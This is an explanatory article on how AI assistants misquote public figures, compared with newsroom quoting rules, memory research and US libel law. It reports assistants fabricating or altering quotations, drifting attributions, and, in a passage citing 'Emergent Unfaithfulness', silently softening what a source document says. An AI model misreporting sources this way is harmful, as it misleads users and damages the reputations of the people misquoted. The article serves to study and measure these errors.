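# How AI models report what public figures said: misquotation, wrong attribution and lost context

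## What a quotation promises and how a report of speech goes wrong

People often ask AI models what public figures said, for example what a minister told parliament about a tax or what a chief executive promised investors. The answer usually comes from an assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, which runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text with likely words. A model can make up a statement, or it can take a real one and change the wording, name the wrong speaker, give the wrong date or leave out the sentence that qualified it. Reporters also make these mistakes with real speech, and newsrooms had rules against them long before AI.

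### Direct quotation, paraphrase and the mixed form

A writer who quotes someone directly, usually in quotation marks, promises that the speaker used exactly those words in that order, so a reader can judge the tone or argue over a single verb. A paraphrase reports speech in the writer's own words, without quotation marks. The writer promises only to keep the meaning, and may shorten what was said, tidy the grammar or replace jargon.

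Many reports mix quotation and paraphrase, as in 'The minister called the plan "reckless" and asked for a new one.' The quotation marks mean that the minister used the word "reckless", while the rest of the sentence is the reporter's paraphrase. Fragments like this are easy to misuse because the reader relies on the paraphrase to know what the quoted word referred to. For example, the minister may have said "reckless" about an earlier draft.

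The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes what a good answer to a news question needs and how assistants fall short. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published it that October as a companion to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which 22 broadcasters assessed four assistants. According to the Toolkit, attributing verbatim words to someone can bring legal liability and creates a "much higher expectation of exactitude than simple paraphrasing". It requires the words in both full and partial quotations to match the cited source.

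Quotation marks indicate only that the words are exact. A reader also relies on the reporter for the speaker's name and the occasion, meaning when, where and to whom the person spoke, and what they were responding to. A report can therefore quote every word correctly and still mislead if the speaker or the occasion is wrong or missing.

### One answer, six faulty reports

In this made-up example, Ellen Varga is a transport minister. On 4 March a member of a parliamentary committee asks her about last year's railway accounts, and she answers: "The night trains are, in my view, a poor use of public money. If passengers come back this summer, I will keep them." The committee's transcript is the source record, the document anyone can use to check a quotation. Each report below gets her answer wrong. The last column gives the closest of the headings that the EBU and the BBC use to sort such errors.

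| What goes wrong | The faulty report | Nearest heading |
|---|---|---|
| Words altered | Varga called the night trains "a waste of public money". | Altered quotes |
| Paraphrase put in quotation marks | "I doubt the night trains are worth the cost," Varga said. | Altered or fabricated quotes |
| Wrong speaker | The prime minister called the night trains "a poor use of public money". | Inaccurate or misleading speaker attribution |
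| Wrong occasion | In September, with the night trains full again, Varga called them "a poor use of public money". | Inaccurate representation of chronology |
| Qualifying sentence dropped | "The night trains are, in my view, a poor use of public money," Varga said. | Omitting significant detail |
| Opinion turned into fact | The night trains are a poor use of public money. | Failure to signpost opinion |

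The Toolkit groups faulty direct quotations under four headings: fabricated, altered, wrongly or misleadingly attributed, and badly signposted. It defines an altered quotation as one that matches the source only in part, so somebody said something, but not in the way the answer claims. Changing "poor use" to "waste" is a small edit, but it turns a judgement about value for money into an accusation.

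A model may put quotation marks around a newspaper's paraphrase, such as a report that Varga doubted whether the night trains were worth the cost. The sense is close, but Varga never spoke the sentence. Such a quotation counts as altered if it keeps some of the speaker's words and as fabricated if it keeps none. The signposting heading covers the reverse fault, in which an assistant reproduces someone's exact words without marking them as a quotation.

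Misattribution means crediting words or an opinion to the wrong person or organisation. The Toolkit's heading for it also covers misleading descriptions of the right speaker, such as introducing Varga as "a railway expert". A separate heading covers opinions credited to the wrong source, including a news organisation that only reported someone else's view.

The September report has the right words and the right speaker. But Varga had promised to keep the trains if passengers returned, and the new date makes the minister seem to condemn the trains after passengers had come back. None of the Toolkit's quotation headings fits this error. The closest match is confusion about the order of events, which the Toolkit lists under general errors of accuracy.

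Dropping the second sentence is context-stripping, which means reporting words without the date, the question, the neighbouring sentences or the tone that a reader needs to understand them as the speaker meant them. The Toolkit treats missing context as a separate category from the accuracy of quotations. Every quotation leaves something out, so the Toolkit sensibly tests whether the omission makes the answer inaccurate or misleading.

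The last report leaves out the speaker altogether. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "viewpoint distortion": a summary presents what someone said as a fact about the world, so if the speaker was wrong, the summary repeats the mistake as truth. Annotators found it in 20.8% of 192 conversation summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B. The conversations were between a person and an AI assistant, so the percentage does not carry over to reports about politicians. Ramnath and colleagues also treat the error as partly a matter of judgement, acceptable where little is at stake, but a good deal is at stake in a report of a minister's view on public spending.

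These faults can combine. If a model reports that the prime minister called the night trains "a waste of public money" in September, its answer contains three of them.

### How distortion differs from invention

An invented quotation is a direct quotation with no source, because nobody said it or anything close to it. Much writing about AI calls both invention and distortion "hallucination". In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) applies the word to any plausible output with fabricated or inaccurate content. A term this broad suits a general discussion of misinformation, but it is less useful for checking a quotation, because invented and distorted quotations produce different search results and need different corrections.

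A reader who doubts the "waste of public money" line and searches the web for it will find reports of a committee hearing with the right minister, the night trains and a critical remark about money. A hurried reader may well stop checking there. With an invented quotation, the same search would probably find nothing similar, and the reader's doubt would grow.

An editor can only delete an invented quotation, but can correct distorted speech by restoring the words from the transcript, fixing the name, or putting back the date and the missing sentence. Distorted speech can also be harder to detect automatically. A program that searches the transcript for the exact string will catch "waste", but it will miss the errors in the September report and the report without the qualifying sentence, because every quoted word is in the transcript.

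The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses a similar distinction for generated text. It calls output that contradicts the source intrinsic hallucination, and output that the source cannot verify extrinsic hallucination. An altered quotation roughly matches the intrinsic kind and an invented one the extrinsic kind. Context-stripping fits neither, because the survey counts a summary as hallucinated if part of it lacks support in the source, and every part of a quotation that has merely lost its second sentence is still supported.

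Distortion can be hard to tell from invention because a remark can change gradually. "Poor use" can become "waste" and then "the night trains must go", and no set number of changed words turns a real remark into a made-up one. A model may also join halves of two real sentences into one that nobody spoke. Translation makes the distinction harder still, since an English version of a remark made in Hungarian cannot match it word for word.

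Sometimes the error starts in a secondhand report that the model draws on. A Radio-Canada evaluator, whose notes the Toolkit reproduces, suspected that news outlets' summaries were the source of a phrase that ChatGPT wrongly attributed to Justin Trudeau. Published quotations also differ from their originals when no AI is involved. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) compares quotations that an AI system picked from interview transcripts with those that human researchers had published from the same interviews. In one case where the two differed, the researchers had cut the sentence short, added a comma and removed an ellipsis. Where no source record survives, nobody can say for certain whether a quotation is altered or invented.

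### Quoting from trained parameters

A model can produce a quotation from what it learned in training or from documents a search has just supplied. Many assistants do both, and their answers often don't show which of the two a sentence came from.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, billions of numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. When it answers, the model computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It generates a quotation, including the quotation marks, in the same way as any other text. It has no separate archive of speeches to look things up in, and nothing in this process compares the finished quotation with a transcript.

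A little arithmetic shows how fragile exact wording can be. The probability that a particular sentence comes out word for word is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

As an illustration, if a sentence has 30 tokens and a model gives each correct token a probability of 98%, the model will reproduce the whole sentence exactly about 55% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it will do so about 97% of the time. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the probability of at least one exact copy in n independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 55%, five attempts will almost certainly produce at least one exact copy, but all five will be exact only about one time in twenty. Two people who ask the same model the same question can therefore get different wordings, unless the model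 is set always to choose the most likely token. A slightly wrong version reads just as naturally as the original because it also consists of likely words.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the more often a string of words appears in the training data, the likelier a model is to reproduce it verbatim or nearly so. Experiments have shown that, with minimal prompting, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can produce all or much of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word, though two older Meta models had memorised less of these books. A famous line from an inaugural address should therefore be reproduced more accurately than a remark to a committee that two newspapers printed once. Models may also replace unusual phrases with common ones, turning Varga's "poor use of public money" into the more familiar "waste", but the experiments on books do not test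 this.

There is direct evidence that the link between words and speaker can also be weak. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models isolated quotations from a general collection and asked for the author, with no search and with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet named the right person about 25% to 27% of the time on one set of nearly 8,000 quotations, and 21% to 23% on another. At least six of the other models stayed below 10% on both sets, and the weakest, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 2%. Accuracy rose with the author's fame, measured by the number of Google results for the name. Among authors of similar fame, the models recognised white authors, and white men in particular, more often than others.

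The test is a limited guide to news questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones it used, few of its quotations may have come from public debate, and it gave models a quotation and asked who said it, whereas users more often name a speaker and ask for the words. It still shows that a model can fail to connect a quotation with its author. Models probably make similar mistakes with dates, since people repeat well-known remarks for years without saying when the speaker made them, but Berman and colleagues scored only the name.

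### Quoting from retrieved text

Retrieval means fetching documents, by web search or from a database, and giving them to the model before it answers. In principle this should solve the problem, because the exact words are now in front of the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes the usual steps for a large collection:

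1. The system cuts each document into chunks, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system stores the vectors in a database.
3. When a user asks a question, the system finds the chunks whose vectors lie closest to that of the question. Many systems also search for chunks that share exact words with it.
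4. The system adds the best chunks to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

The first step can remove the speaker and the date. Anthropic gives the example of a chunk containing "the company's revenue grew by 3%", when the company's name and the quarter appear elsewhere in the filing. In a news report of Varga's answer, the name and date may be in the headline and opening paragraph, while the chunk with the quotation has only "the minister". A cut could also fall between the two sentences of the answer, which would remove the condition before the model reads any of the text.

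Anthropic measured part of the harm from lost context. Adding a short explanatory note to the start of each chunk reduced the share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 results from 5.7% to 3.7%, which shows that lost context makes passages harder to find. Lost context could plausibly also make models misquote more often, but the test did not measure this.

The search itself can mix up dates. *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) reports that retrieval based on vectors alone can handle time poorly, and that details such as timestamps and authorship help keep obsolete information out. For example, a minister's statement about night trains in March may have a vector very close to that of the same minister's statement about them in September.

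Once the passage is in the prompt, the model still has to copy it. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes two components that do much of this copying, a previous-token head and an induction head. The previous-token head marks each token with the one that came before it. The induction head then finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and copies whatever followed it there. This works well when the current token has only one possible continuation in the prompt, but the match becomes ambiguous when the same word occurs several times with different words after it.

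In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors when copying a substantial share of strings of zeros and ones and of long number lists. On the longer inputs, their accuracy often fell well below 50%. They did worse on more repetitive strings, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the models matching similar nearby text instead of keeping track of their exact position.

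Ordinary prose repeats itself far less, and the models that Veitsman and colleagues tested copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly. In randomised filler text, their errors began mainly at words that several different words could follow. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* reports that all 21 quotations sampled from an AI system's output appeared verbatim in the interview transcripts. So a model copying from the right passage will often reproduce it accurately. Copying could still go wrong when a prompt contains several near-identical versions of one remark, but none of these experiments tested that.

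Many of the demonstrated errors occur when a model rewrites what it has read. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three assistants documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States and asked them questions a reporter would ask. They observed what they call attribution drift. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. Several answers contained fabricated quotations even though the assistants had the documents, but most errors were overconfident interpretations rather than made-up names or numbers.

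A report can also make a statement sound less certain than it was. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, can lead the model to depart silently from a document it should report. One form of this is softening, in which the model writes that the document "claims" something the document presents as "confirmed".

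Debates are harder to report because they have many speakers. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise European Parliament debates. The summaries tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and they represented English speakers more faithfully than those who spoke in other languages. Common automatic scores do not always reflect such failures. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a summary can turn a speaker's opposition into support and still score well, because most of its words and topics match the debate.

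Assistants that search the web usually draw on several articles at once, and articles on the same speech tend to resemble each other. Most retrieval systems process each chunk of text separately. *CHOP* (2026) identifies this as a cause of incomplete or misleading answers, especially when documents are near-duplicates. Adding explanatory notes to the chunks does not fully solve the problem. *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the system still returns disconnected fragments when information on a topic is scattered across documents.

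It is well established that models make errors when they summarise several documents. *From Single to Multi* (2024) found that models hallucinated however many documents they received. It also traced errors to the inputs by looking for shared strings of 50 characters, and three of the five models, all now old, drew slightly more on the last documents in the prompt. It is less certain that merging documents also damages quotations, but it could. For example, one newspaper prints Varga's exact words, and another writes, without quotation marks, that the minister thinks the night trains are a waste of money. A model that blends the two articles may put the second newspaper's wording in quotation marks.

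## How journalists are expected to quote, and how people do in practice

Newsrooms agree that reporters may never invent a quotation, but disagree about how much they may tidy a real one. An edit that one news agency accepts would be an error at another, so anyone who tests an AI model's quotations has to choose a standard first. People also fall short of these standards, and several decades of research show roughly how often and in what way.

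### Changing the words

The Associated Press (2024), an American news agency, forbids its staff to alter quotations, even to correct the speaker's grammar. If a quotation is clumsy, the reporter should paraphrase it faithfully, or leave it out if its meaning is too unclear to paraphrase. Staff who break the agency's rules can be disciplined and, in serious cases, dismissed. The agency's usage manual, the Stylebook, is slightly more lenient. According to Writing Explained's *AP Style Quotations in the News*, it allows reporters to replace a casual slip of the tongue with an ellipsis, but only with extreme caution.

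Reuters' *Standards & Values* calls quotations "sacrosanct" but lets reporters delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays exactly the same. It says correcting a grammatical error "may be valid", but rewording an entire phrase is not. The Canadian Press, Canada's national news agency, corrects obvious slips of grammar that would needlessly embarrass the speaker. It also removes "ahs", routine vulgarities and meaningless repetitions, according to a passage from its stylebook that the Canadian Journalism Foundation reproduces.

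Suppose Ellen Varga, the made-up transport minister, tells a reporter in a corridor, "These trains, they loses, ah, they loses money every single night."

| | Associated Press | Reuters | Canadian Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip of grammar | Leave it or paraphrase | May correct it | Corrects it if obvious and needlessly embarrassing |
| "Ah" or a repeated phrase | Ellipsis, with extreme caution | May delete it if the sense is unchanged | Deletes it |
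| Clumsy phrase | Paraphrase | Usually paraphrase | Does not revise it |
| Possible printed version | Varga said the trains lose money "every single night". | "These trains, they lose money every single night," Varga said. | "These trains, they lose money every single night," Varga said. |

A program that compared the Reuters version with a recording word by word would report that the quotation had been altered, even though a Reuters editor could reasonably call the quotation correct.

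Reporters use ellipses to mark words they have removed from a quotation and square brackets to enclose words they have added, as in "[The trains] lose money". A marked edit can still mislead readers. For example, Varga told the committee that the night trains were, "in my view", a poor use of public money. Replacing "in my view" with an ellipsis would show that words were cut, but it would make the remark sound more certain. The Associated Press therefore wants ellipses to be rare and never to change the speaker's meaning. The Reuters rule on deletions does not mention ellipses, so readers may not be able to tell that a reporter cut anything.

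Reporters can also avoid a garbled sentence by quoting only a few words of it, but the Associated Press Stylebook discourages this when the words are ordinary. Quotation marks around "on Tuesday" add no information and may suggest that the reporter doubts the day. The Stylebook also warns that a reporter can misquote someone by printing a startling remark without its qualifiers.

### Naming the speaker and the setting

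The Associated Press requires reporters to attribute anything that someone could reasonably dispute. They should give the speaker's full name and enough detail to show why the speaker is credible. If the words come from an email, a report or a news release, they should mention that too. In separate guidance on anonymous sources, the Associated Press bans quoting social media posts by people whose real identity is unknown, even if the post is amusing.

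Reuters asks reporters always to give the context or circumstances of a quotation. The Associated Press asks for the setting, such as a press conference, phone interview or hallway conversation, only "when relevant". Both agencies tell reporters to describe a smile or gesture that changes how the words come across. Under the *Accuracy* standard of the American public broadcaster PBS, a programme can mislead its audience by quoting someone without correctly reflecting what that person was asked.

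None of these rules specifically mentions the date of a quote. Reporters may not need the reminder, since most news stories concern something said that day or week. An AI assistant may draw on articles from several years at once, so its readers need the date more than a newspaper's readers.

Broadcasters can also mislead by cutting a recording. The Associated Press's *Telling the Story* forbids staff to edit within an audio clip of a newsmaker, though they may shorten a clip with a visible transition if this preserves the speaker's meaning. The BBC's editorial guidelines set a broader rule that the BBC must not knowingly and materially mislead its audiences. The Broadcasting Code of Ofcom, which regulates the BBC, also calls for programmes to represent edited contributions fairly.

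The BBC failed to do this in a 2024 edition of its current affairs programme *Panorama*. Experienced professionals who had the full recording joined two parts of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021 that were more than 50 minutes apart. The words were all Trump's, but removing their context made him seem to say, without a break, that he would walk to the Capitol with the crowd and that they would "fight like hell". The BBC apologised in November 2025 and accepted that the edit had given the mistaken impression of a direct call for violence.

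### Quoting across languages

The agencies set different standards for translated quotations. The Associated Press asks for a faithful translation and, where appropriate, a note of the language spoken. Reuters prefers an idiomatic translation to a pedantically literal one, and requires the tone to match the original.

Reuters also warns against translating a quotation back into the language the speaker used. If an American newspaper prints an interview with a French politician in English, a reporter who translates the answers back into French will almost certainly produce words the politician never used, and sometimes very different ones. Reuters recommends reported speech in such cases, with as few quotations as possible. An assistant that answers a French user from an English article can make the same mistake, and the result will look like an original French quotation.

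### Codes with general principles

A professional code can also leave quotations to the journalist's judgement. The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) had no specific rule about quotations. It told American journalists to provide context, use original sources whenever possible, identify sources clearly and never deliberately distort facts. The previous version, from 1996, included a rule that quotations, among other things, must not misrepresent or oversimplify.

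The Society replaced the 2014 code in October 2026. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) reported that August that the Society had set out to revise it with AI and independent "creator journalists" in mind. According to the SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026), 93% of voting members approved the changes, which address machine-generated content, verification and the transparency of sources. The code is still voluntary guidance that the Society does not enforce, although a reporter for the Associated Press can lose a job over an altered quotation.

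### Exact words or tidied speech

Reporters have long disagreed about whether to tidy quotations. Susan Feeney, then a political reporter at the *Dallas Morning News*, told the *American Journalism Review* that "quote marks are sacred". If a remark was incomprehensible, Feeney would paraphrase it, quote part of it or mark the gap with an ellipsis. Other reporters would simply delete a stray sentence from the middle of an answer and join the rest, and some thought that editing a quotation helped both the speaker and the reader.

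The argument for tidying quotations is that readers notice an "ah" or a repeated word that listeners barely register, so a faithful transcript can make an articulate person look confused. On this view, a lightly edited quotation gives a truer impression of what it was like to hear the speaker. It may also be fairer to people who have little practice with reporters or who are speaking a second language. Some journalism textbooks would allow corrections only for people unused to interviews, such as a witness to an accident, but not for a minister.

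Official records of speech are edited too. Hansard, the report of debates in the British Parliament, leaves out repetitions and corrects obvious mistakes, but keeps everything that adds to the meaning. A quotation copied exactly from Hansard can therefore differ from the recording. Anyone checking a quotation from Parliament needs to know whether the writer used Hansard or the recording.

The main reason to quote people's exact words is trust. Readers cannot see a silent edit, so they have to rely on the reporter's opinion that it was harmless, which may be wrong. Cutting a pause may hide a minister's reluctance to answer, and a hurried editor may see a small change such as "poor use" to "waste" as an improvement in style. Correcting grammar can also make a quotation duller and the speaker seem less real. The CJF article gives the example of a fisherman who did not want "our money took to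 Toronto". Reuters adds that a reporter's job is neither to make people look good nor to expose them to ridicule.

The strict rule seems better for public figures, because their exact words often have political or financial consequences and a reporter who dislikes the wording can paraphrase. It suits AI models even more, because a model working from text usually has no record of a speaker's pauses, while a reporter who was in the room can judge whether a pause meant anything.

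*Quotations as Demonstrations* (1990), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig, sets out a well-known theory of quotation, which challenges the idea that quoting promises exact words. Clark and Gerrig compare quoting someone to imitating the way someone walks. A person who imitates a friend's limp copies the limp but not the friend's coat. Similarly, a person telling a story may reproduce a speaker's accent, tone or anger, and listeners work out from the situation which features are meant to match.

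Clark and Gerrig point to quotations that could not be exact. People quote speakers of other languages in translation, replace boring parts with "blah blah blah", and quote things somebody might say tomorrow. Nobody feels deceived by this, so quoting someone cannot, in general, mean giving their exact words.

The argument is convincing about conversation, but it does not justify inexact quotation in a newspaper. If the situation determines which features a quotation should match, the words should match in a news report, because newsrooms have told readers to expect that. AI assistants are a harder case because they answer conversationally but often use quotation marks and links, as a news article would. A user who sees a minister's words in quotation marks beside a link to a newspaper will probably expect them to meet the newspaper's standard.

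### How accurately people report speech

People remember what someone meant much better than the exact words. The psychologist Jacqueline Sachs showed this in *Recognition Memory for Syntactic and Semantic Aspects of Connected Discourse* (1967). Participants heard short passages, each followed by a sentence that was either identical to one in the passage or slightly different. When tested immediately, they noticed most changes. After another 80 syllables of speech, which took less than half a minute, they still noticed changes in meaning but mostly missed changes to the form alone. Recognising a sentence is easier than producing it, so people who quote from memory will probably do worse.

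The Watergate scandal produced a famous test of how well someone remembers a public figure's words. In June 1973 John Dean, a former White House lawyer, told a Senate committee about his conversations with President Nixon in such detail that some reporters compared Dean to a tape recorder. The public then learned that Nixon had recorded the meetings. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony with transcripts of two of these meetings.

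Dean had testified that at the first meeting, in September 1972, Nixon praised Dean's work and said that an aide had kept him informed. The transcript contradicted this, and Neisser concluded that "hardly a word" of this part of the account was true. Dean had even got the gist of individual remarks wrong. But he was right that Nixon knew about the cover-up, and Neisser thought that Dean had blended many conversations into one. A model makes a similar error when it has read many reports about a politician and produces a remark that fits the politician's views but that the politician never made.

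Reporters have notes and often a recording, so they seldom rely on memory alone. In *Between Quotation Marks*, the linguist Adrienne Lehrer (1989) compared newspaper quotations with recordings of the events. Many of the quotations differed from the recordings, but most of the changes were minor and didn't affect the meaning. Her finding supports both sides of the dispute over tidying quotations, because newspapers often broke the promise of exact words but seldom misled readers badly.

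For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier asked sources for stories in 14 American newspapers to check those stories, and they reported errors in 61% of them. The figure includes misspelt names, wrong numbers and complaints about emphasis as well as misquotations, so it is not an error rate for quotations. It also depends on the sources' judgement, and they may regret what they said or misremember it.

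Medical researchers have better numbers for a related task, reporting what a document contains. They use "quotation accuracy" to mean whether a cited article supports the claim attached to it, so most of these "quotations" are paraphrases. Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas combined 46 studies in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine* (2025) and found that about 17% of such claims were wrong. Roughly half of the errors were serious. Their earlier review, from 2015, had put the total at about 25%. The people who made these errors were experts who could have checked the cited articles, and they weren't working to a news deadline.

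### How quotations affect readers

Readers give direct quotations extra weight, so a faulty quotation is more harmful than a faulty paraphrase. In *The Impact of Quotation in News Reports on Issue Perception*, Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann (1993) gave participants versions of a news report that differed in whether people were quoted directly or paraphrased. Participants' views of the issue moved towards the side quoted directly, although a paraphrase gave much the same information.

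A reporter can therefore tilt a balanced story by quoting one politician and paraphrasing the other. An AI summary can do the same, perhaps only because the source article had a lively quotation from one side. Checking individual quotations wouldn't catch this, since each could be exact. Reuters comes close to addressing the problem when it warns that selective use of quotations can be unbalanced.

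In *Quoted Out of Context* (2005), Matthew McGlone used the word "contextomy" for an excerpt that distorts what its author meant. He found that people who read such an excerpt formed a false impression of the speaker. Restoring the full passage did not completely correct that impression, because it influenced how people interpreted the original.

A link to the full transcript is therefore a limited remedy. Some readers will never open it, and those who do may read Varga's whole answer in the light of the part they saw first. Including the qualifying sentence with the quotation would be safer. However, McGlone's experiments tested excerpts that reversed or seriously distorted the speaker's meaning, and a milder omission may be easier to correct.

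Readers may also blame news providers for an AI assistant's mistakes. In *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), the BBC found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to summarise news accurately. People blamed the news provider as well as the AI company for errors in AI summaries, even if the assistant had introduced them. A newspaper that printed Varga's words correctly could therefore lose readers' trust because an assistant changed them. As a news provider, the BBC has an interest in this result, and people may react to a real mistake differently from how they say they would in a survey. The BBC also asked about news summaries in general, so it is unclear whether a misquoted politician would blame the newspaper too.

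### What to expect of a model

Which human standard a model should be held to depends on whether it has the source text. A model that answers from its trained parameters resembles a person quoting from memory, which people do badly. Newsrooms would not print a politician's words from memory, so matching human memory is too low a standard for an answer in quotation marks. A model with the transcript in its prompt resembles a reporter with a recording. The Associated Press would expect that reporter to get every quoted word right, and it is reasonable to expect the same of the model.

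Because newsrooms disagree about tidying quotes, a fair test should record the kind of change as well as the number of exact matches. Reuters allows a reporter to remove an "ah", but no newsroom would accept changing "poor use" to "waste". A test that counts both as failures will judge a model more harshly than many newspapers would. A test that accepts every change that seems to keep the meaning will be looser than the standards of all three agencies. The test should also score separately whether the model gets the speaker and the setting right.

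The studies of people have limits as a baseline. Lehrer and Maier studied newspapers before reporters could routinely get an automatic transcript within minutes, so today's reporters may quote more accurately. Sachs tested ordinary listeners on prepared passages. Dean was one man under great pressure, with reasons to present himself well. Baethge and Jergas measured claims about written articles. A real comparison would test people and models on the same speeches with the same materials, and none of these studies did that.

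Error rates also don't measure what happens after a mistake. The Associated Press requires its staff to label a correction as a correction and to ask subscribers who used the faulty story to carry the correction too. A minister misquoted in a news story can see it and complain, but will usually never learn of a misquotation that an AI assistant gives one user in a private conversation. Even if a model misquotes no more often than a reporter, fewer of its mistakes are likely to reach someone who can correct them.

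## When a misquotation is unlawful

American libel law tolerates more misquotation than the news agencies do. Reuters forbids reporters to reword an entire phrase inside quotation marks, but a politician who sues over the new wording will usually lose unless it changed the meaning, was damaging, and came from someone who knew or suspected it was wrong. German courts protect the speaker more strongly, and can treat words falsely attributed to someone as an injury even if they are not insulting.

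### Masson v. New Yorker Magazine

The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after turning against Freud's theories. The journalist Janet Malcolm taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him and wrote a long profile for *The New Yorker* in 1983, with lengthy passages in quotation marks. Masson sued for libel, which in California means a false written statement that exposes people to contempt or ridicule or harms them in their work.

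The Supreme Court considered six passages, none of which appeared on the tapes as Malcolm had printed it. Malcolm said she had not taped every conversation, and that she had typed up her notes of the others and thrown away the handwritten originals. Masson denied that she had taken any notes.

| Printed words | Nearest words on tape | Supreme Court, 1991 | Second jury, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior colleagues saw Masson as "like an intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "a private asset but a public liability" | A jury could find a material change | Not proved false |
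| Freud's house would have been "a place of sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was "priceless"; elsewhere, talk of "great parties" | A closer question, but one for a jury | Not proved false |
| Masson took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No material change | Not at issue |
| On calling psychoanalysis sterile: "I don't know why I put it in" | "I really believe it" | A jury could find a material change | Not defamatory |
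| Analysts would call Masson "the greatest analyst who ever lived" | He held "a position that no other analyst holds" | A jury could find a material change | Not proved false |
| Asked to keep silent because it was honourable, Masson was "the wrong man" | The same phrase, after a plea that also offered to save his face and perhaps restore his job | A jury could find a material change | No actual malice |

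Masson argued that a writer who knowingly changes a quotation, beyond correcting grammar and syntax, has published a falsehood. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, disagreed. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct sentences, and they know that some of the words are their own. Even reporters who work from a tape have to add punctuation and make rambling answers readable. Kennedy saw no way for a jury to separate tidying from other changes except by asking what the sentence means to a reasonable reader. Libel law also exists to compensate people for damage to their reputation, and a change that leaves the meaning intact doesn't cause any.

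The Court therefore held that even a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning. Meaning here includes how the speaker said something and the fact that they said it at all. Kennedy gave the example of John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had invented this boast, it could have harmed Lennon's reputation whether or not the comparison was accurate.

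The Court also rejected the appeals court's looser test, which protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Kennedy replied that readers take quotation marks to mean they are reading the speaker's statement, not the writer's interpretation of it. The same reasoning would apply to a paraphrase that an AI model puts in quotation marks. The paraphrase would pass the Court's test if it kept the speaker's meaning, but not if it was merely one defensible reading of an ambiguous answer.

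Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, would have been stricter. White thought that if Malcolm knew Masson had not said the words, she had published a knowing falsehood. He complained that under the majority's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". Writers who were unsure of the wording could leave out the quotation marks. That answers Kennedy's point about notes well, and the Associated Press gives its reporters much the same advice. The disagreement had little practical effect, because White also thought that a misquotation had to be libellous. He differed from the majority on only one passage, about Masson's middle name.

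The Supreme Court had decided only that a jury could find for Masson on the other five passages. In 1993 a jury found all five false and defamatory, Judge Lynch wrote in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc* (1993). It also found that Malcolm had published two of them knowing that they were false or recklessly disregarding whether they were. But the jurors could not agree on damages and were reportedly stuck between $1 and $1 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Libel Verdict Sends Tremors Through US Newsrooms*.

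A second jury found for Malcolm in 1994, and a federal appeals court upheld the result in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine Inc* (Alarcon, 1996). The second jury found only the "wrong man" passage both false and defamatory, according to RCFP's *Jury finds New Yorker writer acted without actual malice* (1994). In *Janet Malcolm's License to Lie*, Taylor counts 33 words that Malcolm cut from a 40-word sentence in that passage. The two juries disagreed about whether three of the quotations were false, perhaps because the second jury believed Malcolm's account of the untaped conversations. A court may have to decide whose memory to trust when there is no source record.

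### What a public figure has to prove

A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must also prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. A publisher is reckless only if it had real doubts about the truth, so carelessness is not enough. The public figure must prove actual malice with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Private individuals can usually win by proving negligence.

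In Masson's case, the Supreme Court found enough evidence of actual malice for a trial. Malcolm had the tapes, was not on a tight deadline, and had told her editor that every quotation came from the tapes. A reporter who copies a minister's words from a chatbot without checking is careless, but has not acted with actual malice if they never suspected an error. It is less clear whether a court would find actual malice if an editor knew that assistants often alter quotations and still printed one from an assistant without checking it.

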